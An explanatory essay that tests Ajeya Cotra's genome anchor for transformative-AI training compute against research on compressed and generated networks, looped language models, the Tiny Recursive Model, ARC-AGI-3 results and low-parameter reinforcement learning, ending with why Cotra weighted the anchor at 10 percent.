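A small network can easily generate a much larger one if the result doesn't have to be useful. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size. A larger network needs longer labels for its neurons, but only slightly longer, since ten binary digits can label about a thousand neurons and 34 can label the ten billion or so in the human cortex. A compression ratio is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how well the generated network performs.

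### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists use the term "genomic bottleneck" for the mismatch between the size of the genome and the complexity of the brain's wiring. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) credits the term to a 2019 paper by Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial version that Zador and three colleagues later built.

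The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to store a complete table of the connections between its 302 neurons. The table would take roughly 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. A table for the human cortex would need at least 1e15 bits, which is more than the human genome can hold.

Alexei Koulakov, another member of the team, gave a more exact figure in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. He estimated that the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, which implies a 400,000-fold compression that technology cannot yet match. Cotra's estimate gives the same factor, although she compared numbers of parameters rather than storage space. The two agree because 280 terabytes is close to one byte for each of her 3e14 parameters.

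In their simplest experiment, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a 636,010-parameter network in the ordinary way to recognize handwritten digits, and it was right about 98 percent of the time. They then generated its weights from small networks with only 1,973 parameters in total, a 322-fold compression. The generated network scored 94 percent before any training of its own. When the small networks had only 613 parameters in total, a 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still scored 79 percent, while guessing would score 10 percent. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to the level of guessing, so the small networks had encoded where each weight belonged, not just how large the weights tended to be.

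Results on other tasks varied widely. A network that sorts color photographs into ten categories has about 1.4 million weights. After 92-fold compression, it scored 76 percent before training, compared with 89 percent for the fully trained original. For the video game BeamRider, the network had 3.3 million parameters, and its performance before training stayed nearly perfect up to 3,570-fold compression. Space Invaders gave similar results. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the paper highlights a compression of only 4.9-fold, and performance declined modestly beyond that.

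Some of this compression was possible because the original networks were larger than they needed to be. Shuvaev and colleagues noted that deleting the least useful weights can by itself make a network ten times smaller with little loss of accuracy.

The digit experiment used more data with compression than without it, whereas the genome anchor assumes that a compact specification reduces the amount of data needed. Each round began by training all the weights of the large network directly on 10,000 images. The small networks were then adjusted to reproduce those weights and used to generate a new large network for the next round. After 500 rounds, the large network had processed five million images, or about 83 passes through the training set, compared with about 20 passes in ordinary training. The method therefore searched the large network's full space of weights and compressed what it found.

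Compression also did not generally produce better learners. The generated photo classifier started from a higher score than a random network, but from that score onwards it improved at the same rate. This result is discouraging for the genome anchor, under which a transformative model needs above all to learn efficiently.

Compression sometimes helped when the task changed. Shuvaev and colleagues reused the first two layers of the photo classifier in a network that reads house numbers. The new network learned faster with generated layers than with layers copied directly. The compressed cheetah also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, because the uncompressed one had learned odd tricks that stopped working, such as tumbling on its head. But a network generated for handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing somewhat more slowly than a random one.

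They suggested that future versions could optimize the learning rules together with the wiring. This is feasible in principle, since other researchers have used small networks to generate learning rules, and it would be closer to Byrnes's view of what the genome does. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes another variant, in which the compact network specifies a range of possible values for each weight and chance determines the exact one, much as in a growing brain.

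### Training the compact network directly

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested Cotra's doubt about gradient descent more directly in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They sent the task error straight back to the small network's parameters, as in step 6 above, without first training the weights that the small network generated.

Their large network was a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. In the harder of two memory tasks, it read a stream of zeros and ones and had to report whether the last two digits contained an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on. The researchers trained one module in the ordinary way, copied it whenever the task grew longer, and used the small network to generate the connections between successive modules. The system learned to handle up to 40 digits.

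At the largest module size, the chain has about 243,000 of these connections. Based on the reported sizes, the small network has roughly 3,000 parameters, or about one for every 80 connections. Gradient descent can evidently search a compact space of this kind, at least on a toy problem, but Cotra's concern about a much larger and less regular space remains open.

The saving also grew with the size of the network, because each additional module added thousands of connections but the small network needed hardly any new parameters to generate them. This is the best reason to think that much higher ratios are possible. A mapping that can generate variations of one structure could specify a billion of the brain's repeated structures with only slightly more parameters than it would need for a thousand.

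Hamidi and colleagues measured efficiency as the length of the task solved divided by the number of trained parameters. A network with fewer parameters automatically does better on that measure, so a higher score doesn't show that the compact network learned from less data.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped language model gets more computation from its parameters, without generating new weights, by running the same stack of layers several times on each token before it predicts the next one. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, called Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. One has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion in 48 layers, made by duplicating the original 24 and continuing the training. Both run their layers four times.

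The smaller Ouro roughly matched Qwen3 4B, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It scored 82 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 60 for Qwen3, and the two scored about the same on difficult reasoning tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ouro scored 67 and Qwen3 scored 73. The larger Ouro did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on most tests. Both comparisons imply that Ouro needs about a third as many parameters, but the models also differed in their training data, so looping may not account for the whole saving.

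Even with four loops, Ouro performs about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, or nearly 30 per subjective second, which is close to the middle of Cotra's estimate for typical networks. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops but reduced the number to four because training became unstable. They suspected that repeated passes through the same layers amplified small disturbances.

Looping also didn't help the models store more facts. They held about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops. At that rate, a model with 750 million parameters could store about 190 megabytes. Most of its knowledge would have to be stored outside its parameters.

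Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of looping under better-controlled conditions. They trained 116 models on the same data, all with the same number of layer computations per token, but with some of the layers repeated up to eight times. They then estimated how many distinct parameters an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well:

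effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop,

where r is the number of loops. If looping were as good as adding new layers, the exponent would be 1. If it were useless, the exponent would be 0. At 0.46, four loops make the repeated parameters worth about 1.9 times their number, and eight loops make them worth 2.6 times. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

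If a genome-sized model put all its 750 million parameters in a loop and ran it 400,000 times, each parameter would count as about 380 by the formula, for a total of 280 billion effective parameters. That is about a thousand times fewer than the 3e14 in Cotra's ordinary network, although both would perform the same amount of computation. Schwethelm and colleagues got an exponent of 0.65 with an improved design that passes several streams of information between loops. That would raise the total to about 3 trillion, which is still about 90 times fewer than in Cotra's network. An extrapolation from eight loops to 400,000 deserves little trust, but it supports Cotra's argument that researchers would see little reason to build such a model, because an ordinary network with 280 billion parameters would predict text just as well with a thousandth of the computation per token.

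Predicting text may be an unfavorable test for looped models because it rewards stored knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues cited earlier comparisons in which looped models were worse than ordinary models at recalling facts but as good or better at reasoning. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) evaluated Ouro and ordinary models that researchers had converted into looped ones.

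### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which solves puzzles with two layers and about 7 million parameters. It saves parameters by repeatedly using the same two layers to update a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. Each layer can run up to 336 times on one puzzle, over as many as 16 rounds of improvement.

The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 44.6 percent of the first version and 7.8 percent of the harder second version. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8 percent and 1.3 percent. The tiny model also solved 85 percent of large mazes in another test, and a variant with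 5 million parameters solved 87 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus. DeepSeek R1 solved none of the mazes or Sudokus. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first place among the papers in that year's competition.

DeepSeek R1 has about 96,000 times as many parameters as the tiny model, a ratio within a factor of about four of the saving that the genome anchor needs. But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate copy of the tiny model for each type of puzzle, while DeepSeek R1 can also write essays and computer programs. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary network of 27 million parameters that received similar training on the puzzles and scored 21 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI. The tiny model did twice as well with a quarter of the parameters, which is impressive but far from a 96,000-fold saving.

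The count of 7 million also leaves out the model's task embeddings, each a list of 512 trained numbers that identifies one puzzle. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) gives the size as 7 million "plus task embeddings". For the first version of the test, Jolicoeur-Martineau used 960 puzzles, made about 1,000 altered copies of each by rotating the grids or changing the colors, and gave every copy its own embedding. The embeddings therefore contain as many as 490 million trained numbers, about 70 times the size of the network itself. Including them reduces the saving in parameters compared with DeepSeek R1 to about 1,350-fold.

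The embeddings were essential. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published version of the model that scored 40 percent. When they replaced each puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero. They suggested that the identifier might retrieve a small program for that puzzle, which the shared network then interprets. The model also produced 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle and chose the most common one. Without this vote, it scored 29 percent.

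They also found that repetition contributed less than the design suggests. The model already scored 38.25 percent after the first of its four main cycles, and later cycles added only about two points.

*Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) adapted the Tiny Recursive Model's mechanism to models that produce an answer one character at a time, as language models do. The researchers compared designs that each performed 12 layer computations. An ordinary network with 12 different layers got 80 percent of the characters right in addition problems, while a network that ran a single layer 12 times got 66 percent. Both copied and reversed text perfectly. The version based on the Tiny Recursive Model got only 10 to 12 percent on all three tasks. The models were very small, and the researchers acknowledged that larger ones might behave differently.

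### Comparing the savings with 400,000

The table shows how much further each saving would have to go to reach the genome anchor's factor of 400,000.

| System | Trained parameters | Ordinary network for comparison | Saving | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated network, simulated cheetah | not stated | trained original | 4.9 | 82,000 |
| Generated network, color photographs | about 15,000 | 1.4 million | 92 | 4,300 |
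| Generated network, handwritten digits | 1,973 | 636,010 | 322 | 1,200 |
| Generated network, BeamRider | about 900 | 3.3 million | 3,570 | 110 |
| Generated links between memory modules | about 3,000 | 243,000 | 80 | 5,000 |
| Looped model in the controlled test | 410 million | 580 million | 1.4 | 280,000 |
| Ouro, smaller model | 1.4 billion | 4 billion | 2.9 | 140,000 |
| Ouro, larger model | 2.6 billion | 8 billion | 3.1 | 130,000 |
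| Tiny Recursive Model, network only | 7 million | 671 billion | 96,000 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model with embeddings | about 500 million | 671 billion | 1,350 | 300 |

The large savings all come from systems that do one narrow task. The language models, the closest to a general system, saved at most a factor of three. This doesn't rule out a compact specification for a general learner, because much of what a language model stores is knowledge that a newborn also lacks. But the literal interpretation requires a compact specification that produces a general learner, and none of these systems is an example of that.

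Cotra also defined the literal interpretation in terms of what researchers could design within two to five years of 2020, a period that ended in 2025. No developer had the 3e33 FLOP to train the full model, but a suitable architecture should have shown large advantages at smaller sizes. None did so outside narrow tasks, so her skepticism about the literal interpretation was justified.

### Mixture-of-experts models

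Many of the largest language models have moved in the opposite direction, toward less computation per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Cotra mentioned an early example, Google's GShard, as a design with an unusually low ratio of computation to parameters.

The approach was fairly unusual in 2020. By 2025 it was standard among the largest models with downloadable weights, including those from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta. Companies that keep their weights private generally publish less about their models' designs, so it's harder to know how many of them use it. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it performs about 0.1 FLOP per parameter per token, or 0.4 per subjective second. The genome anchor's ratio is more than 30 million times higher.

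Developers evidently find it worthwhile to add parameters that a model uses only occasionally. This fits Cotra's argument that they would have adopted the reverse design if it worked better. However, their choice depends on having trillions of tokens of text for a large model to learn from. When Jolicoeur-Martineau added experts to the Tiny Recursive Model, which had only a small set of puzzles to learn from, its performance on new puzzles got much worse. Cutting the model from four layers to two had improved that performance.

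Training on trials that last for years would be more like the puzzles than the text. Each trial would take so much compute that a developer would have a strong reason to keep the number of parameters small. Researchers have had little need for such designs so far because most of their data points take little compute, so their preference for large models is weaker evidence about long-horizon training than about language models. A developer might also keep the large model and train most of it on short tasks, as in Cotra's second reading of the genome anchor.

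## Whether genome size limits how much long-horizon training is needed

Cotra found a second reading of the genome anchor more plausible than the literal one, though she was still somewhat skeptical of it. On this reading, developers train an ordinary network with about 3e14 parameters, the number its computation per second would suggest. They don't need to invent an architecture that gets a brain's worth of computation out of 750 million parameters, as the literal reading requires. Most of the training uses short trials that give feedback within seconds or minutes. Some of it has to use trials that last for years, and the size of the genome limits how much.

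### Mixing short and long trials

Most tasks involve skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly and tactics several times in a match, but the player's strategy succeeds or fails only at the end. A language model learns grammar from nearly every word but needs long stretches of text to learn that a character's name must stay the same throughout a novel.

Cotra used an artificial example to show how such skills might combine. A simulated agent has a complicated body that it must learn to control. Once it can move, it gets a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 time steps. Controlling the body is hard, but the agent can tell at once whether a movement worked. Choosing the direction takes 10,000 steps to evaluate, but there is very little to learn. The average horizon is

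(N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M),

where N is the number of data points needed for controlling the body and M the number needed for choosing a direction. If N is a million and M is ten, the average is about 1.1 steps. Cotra didn't know how well this describes real networks, because it is hard to tell what share of a network's capacity serves a particular skill, or whether the question even makes sense.

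People she consulted disagreed about what mixture of short and long trials a transformative model would need. Some expected short trials to dominate, because they thought a model that learns to predict what comes next would learn concepts useful for nearly everything else and then need very little additional training. Others thought that perhaps 1 or 10 percent of the data would have to be long trials, mainly to teach the model to learn complex skills over months or years. In that case, the long trials would account for nearly all the computation.

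A third view was that skills transfer partly from each timescale to the next. In Cotra's version, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Cotra started out closest to the view that long trials dominate but became very uncertain. She thought the question of how much long-horizon training is needed explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

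### The genome as a limit on long trials

On the second reading of the genome anchor, long trials still account for most of the training compute, but biology provides an estimate of how many are needed. Natural selection's feedback took about a generation to arrive, and whatever information it produced had to fit in the genome. Other knowledge comes from faster feedback during life. If a network needs long trials only to acquire what evolution supplied, it may need no more of them than a model with 750 million parameters would.

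The report's formula gives the cost of each part. A network with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points. If these last 32 subjective seconds each, the middle of the short-horizon range, the short part takes

1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP.

The long-horizon part uses the genome anchor's calculation unchanged. Training on its 2.1e10 data points, each about five and a half years long, takes about 4e34 FLOP.

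Long trials make up about one in 30,000 data points but more than 99 percent of the computation. The total is therefore almost the same as under the literal reading, and one estimate can serve for both. The average horizon is about 1.6 hours, within the range of the medium-horizon neural network anchor.

The table applies the formula to each view, assuming a network with 3e14 parameters. The 1 percent row uses the same trial length of about five and a half years.

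| Mixture of trials | Average horizon | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Short trials only | 32 seconds | 2e32 |
| Partial transfer, 80 percent share | 15 minutes | 6e33 |
| Long trials limited by genome size | 1.6 hours | 4e34 |
| 1 percent long trials | 20 days | 1e37 |
| Partial transfer, 20 percent share | 4.4 years | 9e38 |

The short part would use more compute than the long part only if the network needed fewer than about 120 million long trials. The formula gives that number for a model with about 1.2 million parameters, so the part of the design that requires long trials would have to be about 650 times smaller than the genome. Even the 62 megabytes of DNA that selection appears to protect would be about 50 times too large.

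It is doubtful whether genome size sets a limit. When an ordinary network trains on a long trial, gradient descent adjusts all 3e14 parameters rather than a genome-sized subset. The network might therefore need as many long trials as its full parameter count suggests, and the estimate would then match the long-horizon anchor's.

The genome is also compact because cells can read it and grow a brain from it. A network without a similar process might need far more than 750 million parameters to represent the same design. The second reading's limit on long trials still assumes that an ordinary network can store the information evolution produced about as compactly as DNA does, even though that reading seemed to make a developmental mapping unnecessary.

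Other considerations suggest that developers could manage with fewer long trials than the limit allows. Cotra pointed out that people can reward a model immediately for behavior they expect to work out well years later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also imitate experts, who have already learned from long experience. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning, have it chain many together to reach a decision, and then train it to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero used this method for board games.

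Some skills may also extend to longer problems without further training. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on arithmetic with increasingly long numbers would work out the general rules and apply them to much longer numbers. She thought that exploiting all these possibilities would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and that they were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

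### The mouse-genome test

Cotra argued that if either reading of the genome anchor were correct, researchers should already have had more success with meta-learning. Her test case was a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She had estimated that an ordinary network would need about 3e9 parameters to do this and would run at a tenth of the speed of a mouse's brain. She expected training it on hour-long trials to cost about $200 million, and it didn't surprise her that nobody had spent so much on a skill of little commercial value.

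She then took the number of parameters from the mouse genome, which is about as large as the human one, and assumed one data point per parameter:

1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP.

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this comes to $2.7 million, although Cotra gives $2.25 million. AlphaStar had cost around $1 million, so a large company could easily have afforded the experiment. Yet in 2020, despite various attempts, no model could learn a complex skill such as a game in even several subjective minutes. Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

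However, she used different data requirements for the two estimates. The $200 million figure comes from the scaling law, 1700 × P^0.8, which gives the ordinary network about 22 data points per parameter. The genome version gets only one. With the scaling law, it would need 2.1e10 data points, and the calculation becomes

1e11 × 3,600 × 2.1e10 ≈ 7.7e24 FLOP, or $77 million.

Cotra didn't make this calculation. It changes what the test can show, because most of the difference between her two estimates came from changing the rule.

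| | Ordinary network | Mouse-genome version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3e9 | 7.5e8 |
| Cost with one data point per parameter | $11 million | $2.7 million |
| Cost with the scaling law | $230 million | $77 million |

Under either rule, the ordinary network costs only three or four times as much as the genome version. At $77 million, the genome version would have used 77 times as much computation as AlphaStar and three times as much as PaLM, which Google trained two years later, so it is unsurprising that no such model existed in 2020. At one data point per parameter, the ordinary network would also have been affordable, so its absence would count against that hypothesis too, and the test only weakly distinguishes the two hypotheses.

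The reason is the size of the model she chose. An ordinary network with 3e9 parameters has only four times as many parameters as the genome has bytes, so the genome version would save little. On the second reading, about a third of the network's data points would still have to be long. The difference grows with the size of the network. With ten times as many parameters and the full speed of a mouse's brain, the ordinary network would cost about $15 billion and the genome version $770 million. A test at that scale would be much more informative, but nobody could have been expected to pay for it in 2020.

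Other assumptions can strengthen or weaken the test. If only the protected 8.2 percent of the genome counts, the genome version costs about $10 million, and its absence is somewhat more surprising. But Cotra based the one-hour horizon on the task, whereas the genome anchor's horizon is based on the length of a generation. With month-long trials, the cost would rise from $77 million to about $55 billion.

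### Learning unfamiliar games since 2020

Models have since acquired the kind of ability Cotra was looking for. In 2023 DeepMind presented the Adaptive Agent, trained by reinforcement learning on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It could work out a new task in that world within a few minutes, about as quickly as people, without any change to its weights. Its largest version had roughly 500 million parameters, fewer than the genome has bytes. An ordinary network of about that size could evidently learn to learn, at least within one simulated world and over minutes rather than hours.

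A broader test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang et al., *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). To score 100 percent, a player must complete every level of every game in no more actions than a human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in July.

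By late November, *Results* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, showed scores of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The scores depend a great deal on the software that connects the model to the games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent when it could keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 70.3 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software, 81.2 percent.

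The most direct comparison with people comes from an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested around 500 members of the public, who tried about nine games in a 90-minute session. The model kept its reasoning between moves in this comparison.

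Counting actions suits Cotra's question because it measures how much experience a player needs and ignores how much computation the player does between moves. But the games are simpler than commercial video games. They are turn-based, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal. They also take people minutes to learn, whereas Cotra had in mind a game that takes hours. ARC Prize doesn't regard success on them as proof of general intelligence.

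A large commercial model isn't essential. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-contest award to Tufa Labs for a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the final contest with a score of 72.56 percent. Entries in the final had to run offline. Being able to write a program that describes the game probably makes up for some of a small model's weaknesses.

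These results greatly weaken Cotra's test, since models now have the ability they lacked, but they don't support the limit based on genome size. The successful models are language models, which are trained mainly on text, with feedback after every token, and then with reinforcement learning. Their developers can't have used anything close to 20 billion trials of five and a half years. At the speed the genome anchor assumes, a single trial of that length takes 1.7e24 FLOP, two-thirds of the computation Google used to train PaLM. The results fit better with the view that short trials teach most of what a model needs in order to learn efficiently.

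### Longer tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. This differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, the time needed to judge a change during training. A model could have a time horizon of a day even if all its training trials had lasted a few minutes.

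In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The genome anchor's typical trial lasts about 48,000 hours, or about 48,000 times the March 2025 horizon. At one doubling every four months, models would reach tasks that long around the middle of 2030.

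Training horizons have grown too. Cotra told Filan that programs that played Atari games around 2015 had a horizon of only about seven seconds, judging by how steeply their training discounted later rewards. By 2020, programs that played Dota and StarCraft had horizons of 5 to 10 minutes. She expected harder, more realistic tasks to require even longer horizons. Developers now rarely publish how long their training trials last, so it isn't clear how much of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from longer trials and how much from skills that carry over from shorter ones.

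A shortage of long-horizon training should show up in work where feedback comes slowly. Newsroom America reports that models still do worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

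Slow feedback may explain the weakness at designing evaluations, because a designer might not learn for months whether an evaluation was useful. It doesn't explain the philosophy result well, because a person can read and score an argument in minutes. But people disagree about what makes an argument good, so the gap in judgment may have more to do with unclear standards than with long horizons. A developer couldn't close that gap just by running longer trials.

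### Reinforcement learning that changes few parameters

If the second reading is right, a large network trained on short tasks should need only a relatively small adjustment from slow feedback. Research on reinforcement learning for language models has found something similar on a smaller scale.

The research uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For each large table of weights, the developer trains two thin tables and multiplies them to get the addition. In the smallest standard version, called rank 1, the developer trains 8,192 numbers for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, instead of 16.8 million.

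In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines found that these small additions can work as well as training all of a model's parameters when the training is reinforcement learning. *sft v rl* (2025) describes Schulman's explanation, which is that this kind of training supplies very little information. If a program only marks each answer right or wrong, an attempt yields at most about one bit. With 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, the total is at most

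10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits.

Even the rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million trained numbers, far more than it needs to store that much information. For the same reason, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends small adapters for reinforcement learning.

Researchers at Meta went much further in 2026 with *TinyLoRA*, which calculates all the corrections from a handful of trained numbers by combining them with fixed random ones and sharing them across the whole network. With only 13 trained parameters, Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91 percent of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At two bytes each, those parameters take up 26 bytes. The researchers found that reinforcement learning worked with far fewer parameters than training on example solutions. One likely reason is that an example solution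 also contains details that don't matter, such as its exact wording, while a mark of right or wrong concerns only the result.

Pretraining supplies information much faster than long trials do. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that it supplies about 3 bits per token, based on GPT-4's storage capacity and the amount of text it trained on. At three or four tokens per subjective second, that is roughly 10 bits a second. A trial of five and a half years that ends in success or failure supplies at most one bit, so it provides information nearly two billion times more slowly. Developers therefore have good reason to teach a model as much as possible through pretraining and keep long trials for what it can't learn that way.

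The one-bit figure also gives another way to estimate how many long trials the genome anchor needs. The genome can hold 6 billion bits. If each trial supplies one bit at most, training needs at least 6 billion trials to fill that space, which would take

6e9 × 1.7e24 ≈ 1e34 FLOP.

This estimate is between Cotra's stated median of 3e33 FLOP and the 4e34 from her formula, and it doesn't depend on a scaling law. If we count only the DNA that selection protects, it would be about 8e32 FLOP. More detailed scores would lower both estimates, while uninformative trials would raise them.

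The results with small adapters suggest that the true number could be far lower still. Suppose a large network needed long trials only to set the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter. By Cotra's formula, the long part would take about 4e32 FLOP, roughly twice as much as the short part. With 13 parameters, it would take about 2e28 FLOP, which is negligible, although the scaling law can't be trusted for a model that small. The genome would still be an upper limit on the long part, but too high to be useful, and the total would be close to the short-horizon anchor's.

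The experiments don't justify going that far, because they don't show how large the adjustment must be when pretraining hasn't supplied the ability. All these models had been pretrained, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already solve most school mathematics problems. Thirteen numbers can't contain a method for solving them. They probably make the model use abilities it already has more reliably, for example by working through a problem at greater length. The pretraining is not an objection in itself, since the second reading also assumes a network that has learned most of what it needs from short trials.

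Training only a few parameters can also take many trials. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so attempting each one once while training 13 parameters amounts to more than 500 trials per parameter. The experiments weren't designed to minimise the number of trials, which matters little when each takes seconds. If each took five years of subjective time, the number of trials would determine almost all of the compute required.

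The tasks were also short. A person can solve a school mathematics problem in minutes, and a program can check the answer immediately. Cotra expected that models would need long trials to become able to learn complex new skills over months or years. Text on the internet may describe this ability but doesn't train it directly. To measure how much the ability depends on slow feedback, researchers would need to train a pretrained model on tasks lasting weeks or months and record how many trials and parameters it needs to improve.

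## Why the genome anchor got a weight of 10 percent

Cotra doubted both readings of the genome anchor but gave the hypothesis a weight of 10 percent, twice that of the lifetime anchor. A weight in her report is the probability that a hypothesis is roughly right about the least computation needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. It isn't the probability that anyone builds the kind of model the hypothesis describes.

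### What a weight measures

Cotra explained in a footnote that she meant the hypotheses broadly. She would say that a hypothesis had worked out if researchers came up with any training run whose computation fell squarely within its range, even if the run looked nothing like her sketch of the hypothesis. An ordinary network that became transformative after 3e33 FLOP of training on short tasks would therefore count in favor of the genome anchor. For the same reason, Byrnes's argument that the genome corresponds to a learning algorithm should lower the anchor's weight only if it makes totals near 3e33 FLOP less likely.

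The hypotheses' ranges overlap, which makes this definition a little awkward. A run of 1e34 FLOP would fit both the genome anchor and the medium-horizon neural network anchor, so the weights can't strictly be the probabilities of separate events. They make more sense as the proportions in which Cotra mixed the hypotheses to get one overall distribution:

probability that C FLOP is enough = sum of (weight × probability that C is enough under that hypothesis).

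| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these (more computation than the evolution anchor predicts) | not estimated | 10% |

For the last row, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

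Epoch AI's summary swaps two of these figures, giving 15 percent to the short horizon and 20 percent to the long one. Cotra assigned a combined 35 percent to the three hypotheses with the lowest computation, which is possible only if the short horizon has 20 percent. The genome anchor has 10 percent in both accounts.

### How Cotra arrived at 10 percent

Cotra began with the end of the range that required the most compute. After setting aside 10 percent for the chance that even the evolution anchor was too low, she estimated an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon neural network or something requiring less compute would work. She regarded the long-horizon network as a naive default that erred on the side of caution, because it assumed an ordinary architecture, ordinary data requirements and no shortcuts around long trials. She could see how someone might put the probability closer to a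 third, but not much lower.

She then directly chose weights for the four hypotheses that required the least training compute. These weights totaled 65 percent, which left 15 percent for the long-horizon network and 10 percent for the evolution anchor.

Each hypothesis with a lower compute estimate conflicts with some part of the default view. The genome anchor conflicts with very little of it, only the number of long trials. The medium-horizon network got the largest weight because Cotra thought several shortcuts together could plausibly shorten trials from months to hours. The short-horizon network required a reduction about a thousand times larger.

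She assigned 10 percent to the genome anchor hypothesis as a whole, rather than a separate probability to each of its two readings. She preferred the reading about long trials to the literal one, though she didn't think the genome was a much better guide than others to the number of long trials. Both readings imply about the same amount of computation, so a single weight can cover them, and most of it presumably belongs to the reading she preferred.

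She gave Filan a different account a year later. She said she had started by weighting every anchor equally and had then lowered the lifetime and genome anchors. Her reasons for lowering the genome anchor concerned only the literal reading. If the six anchors share 90 percent equally, each gets 15 percent, so the genome anchor's weight fell by a third and the lifetime anchor's by two-thirds. A one-third cut is mild for a design she thought researchers were unlikely to find, and it makes sense only because the other reading doesn't need that design.

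Cotra called the choice of weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and a reader who accepted all her arguments could reasonably have chosen 5 or 15 percent instead of 10.

### Why budgets already tried hardly counted against it

Cotra tested every hypothesis by discounting amounts of computation that companies could already afford. The more probability a hypothesis lost, the less she trusted it. The lifetime anchor lost about 30 percent of its distribution, the short-horizon network about 10 percent, and the genome anchor less than 5 percent.

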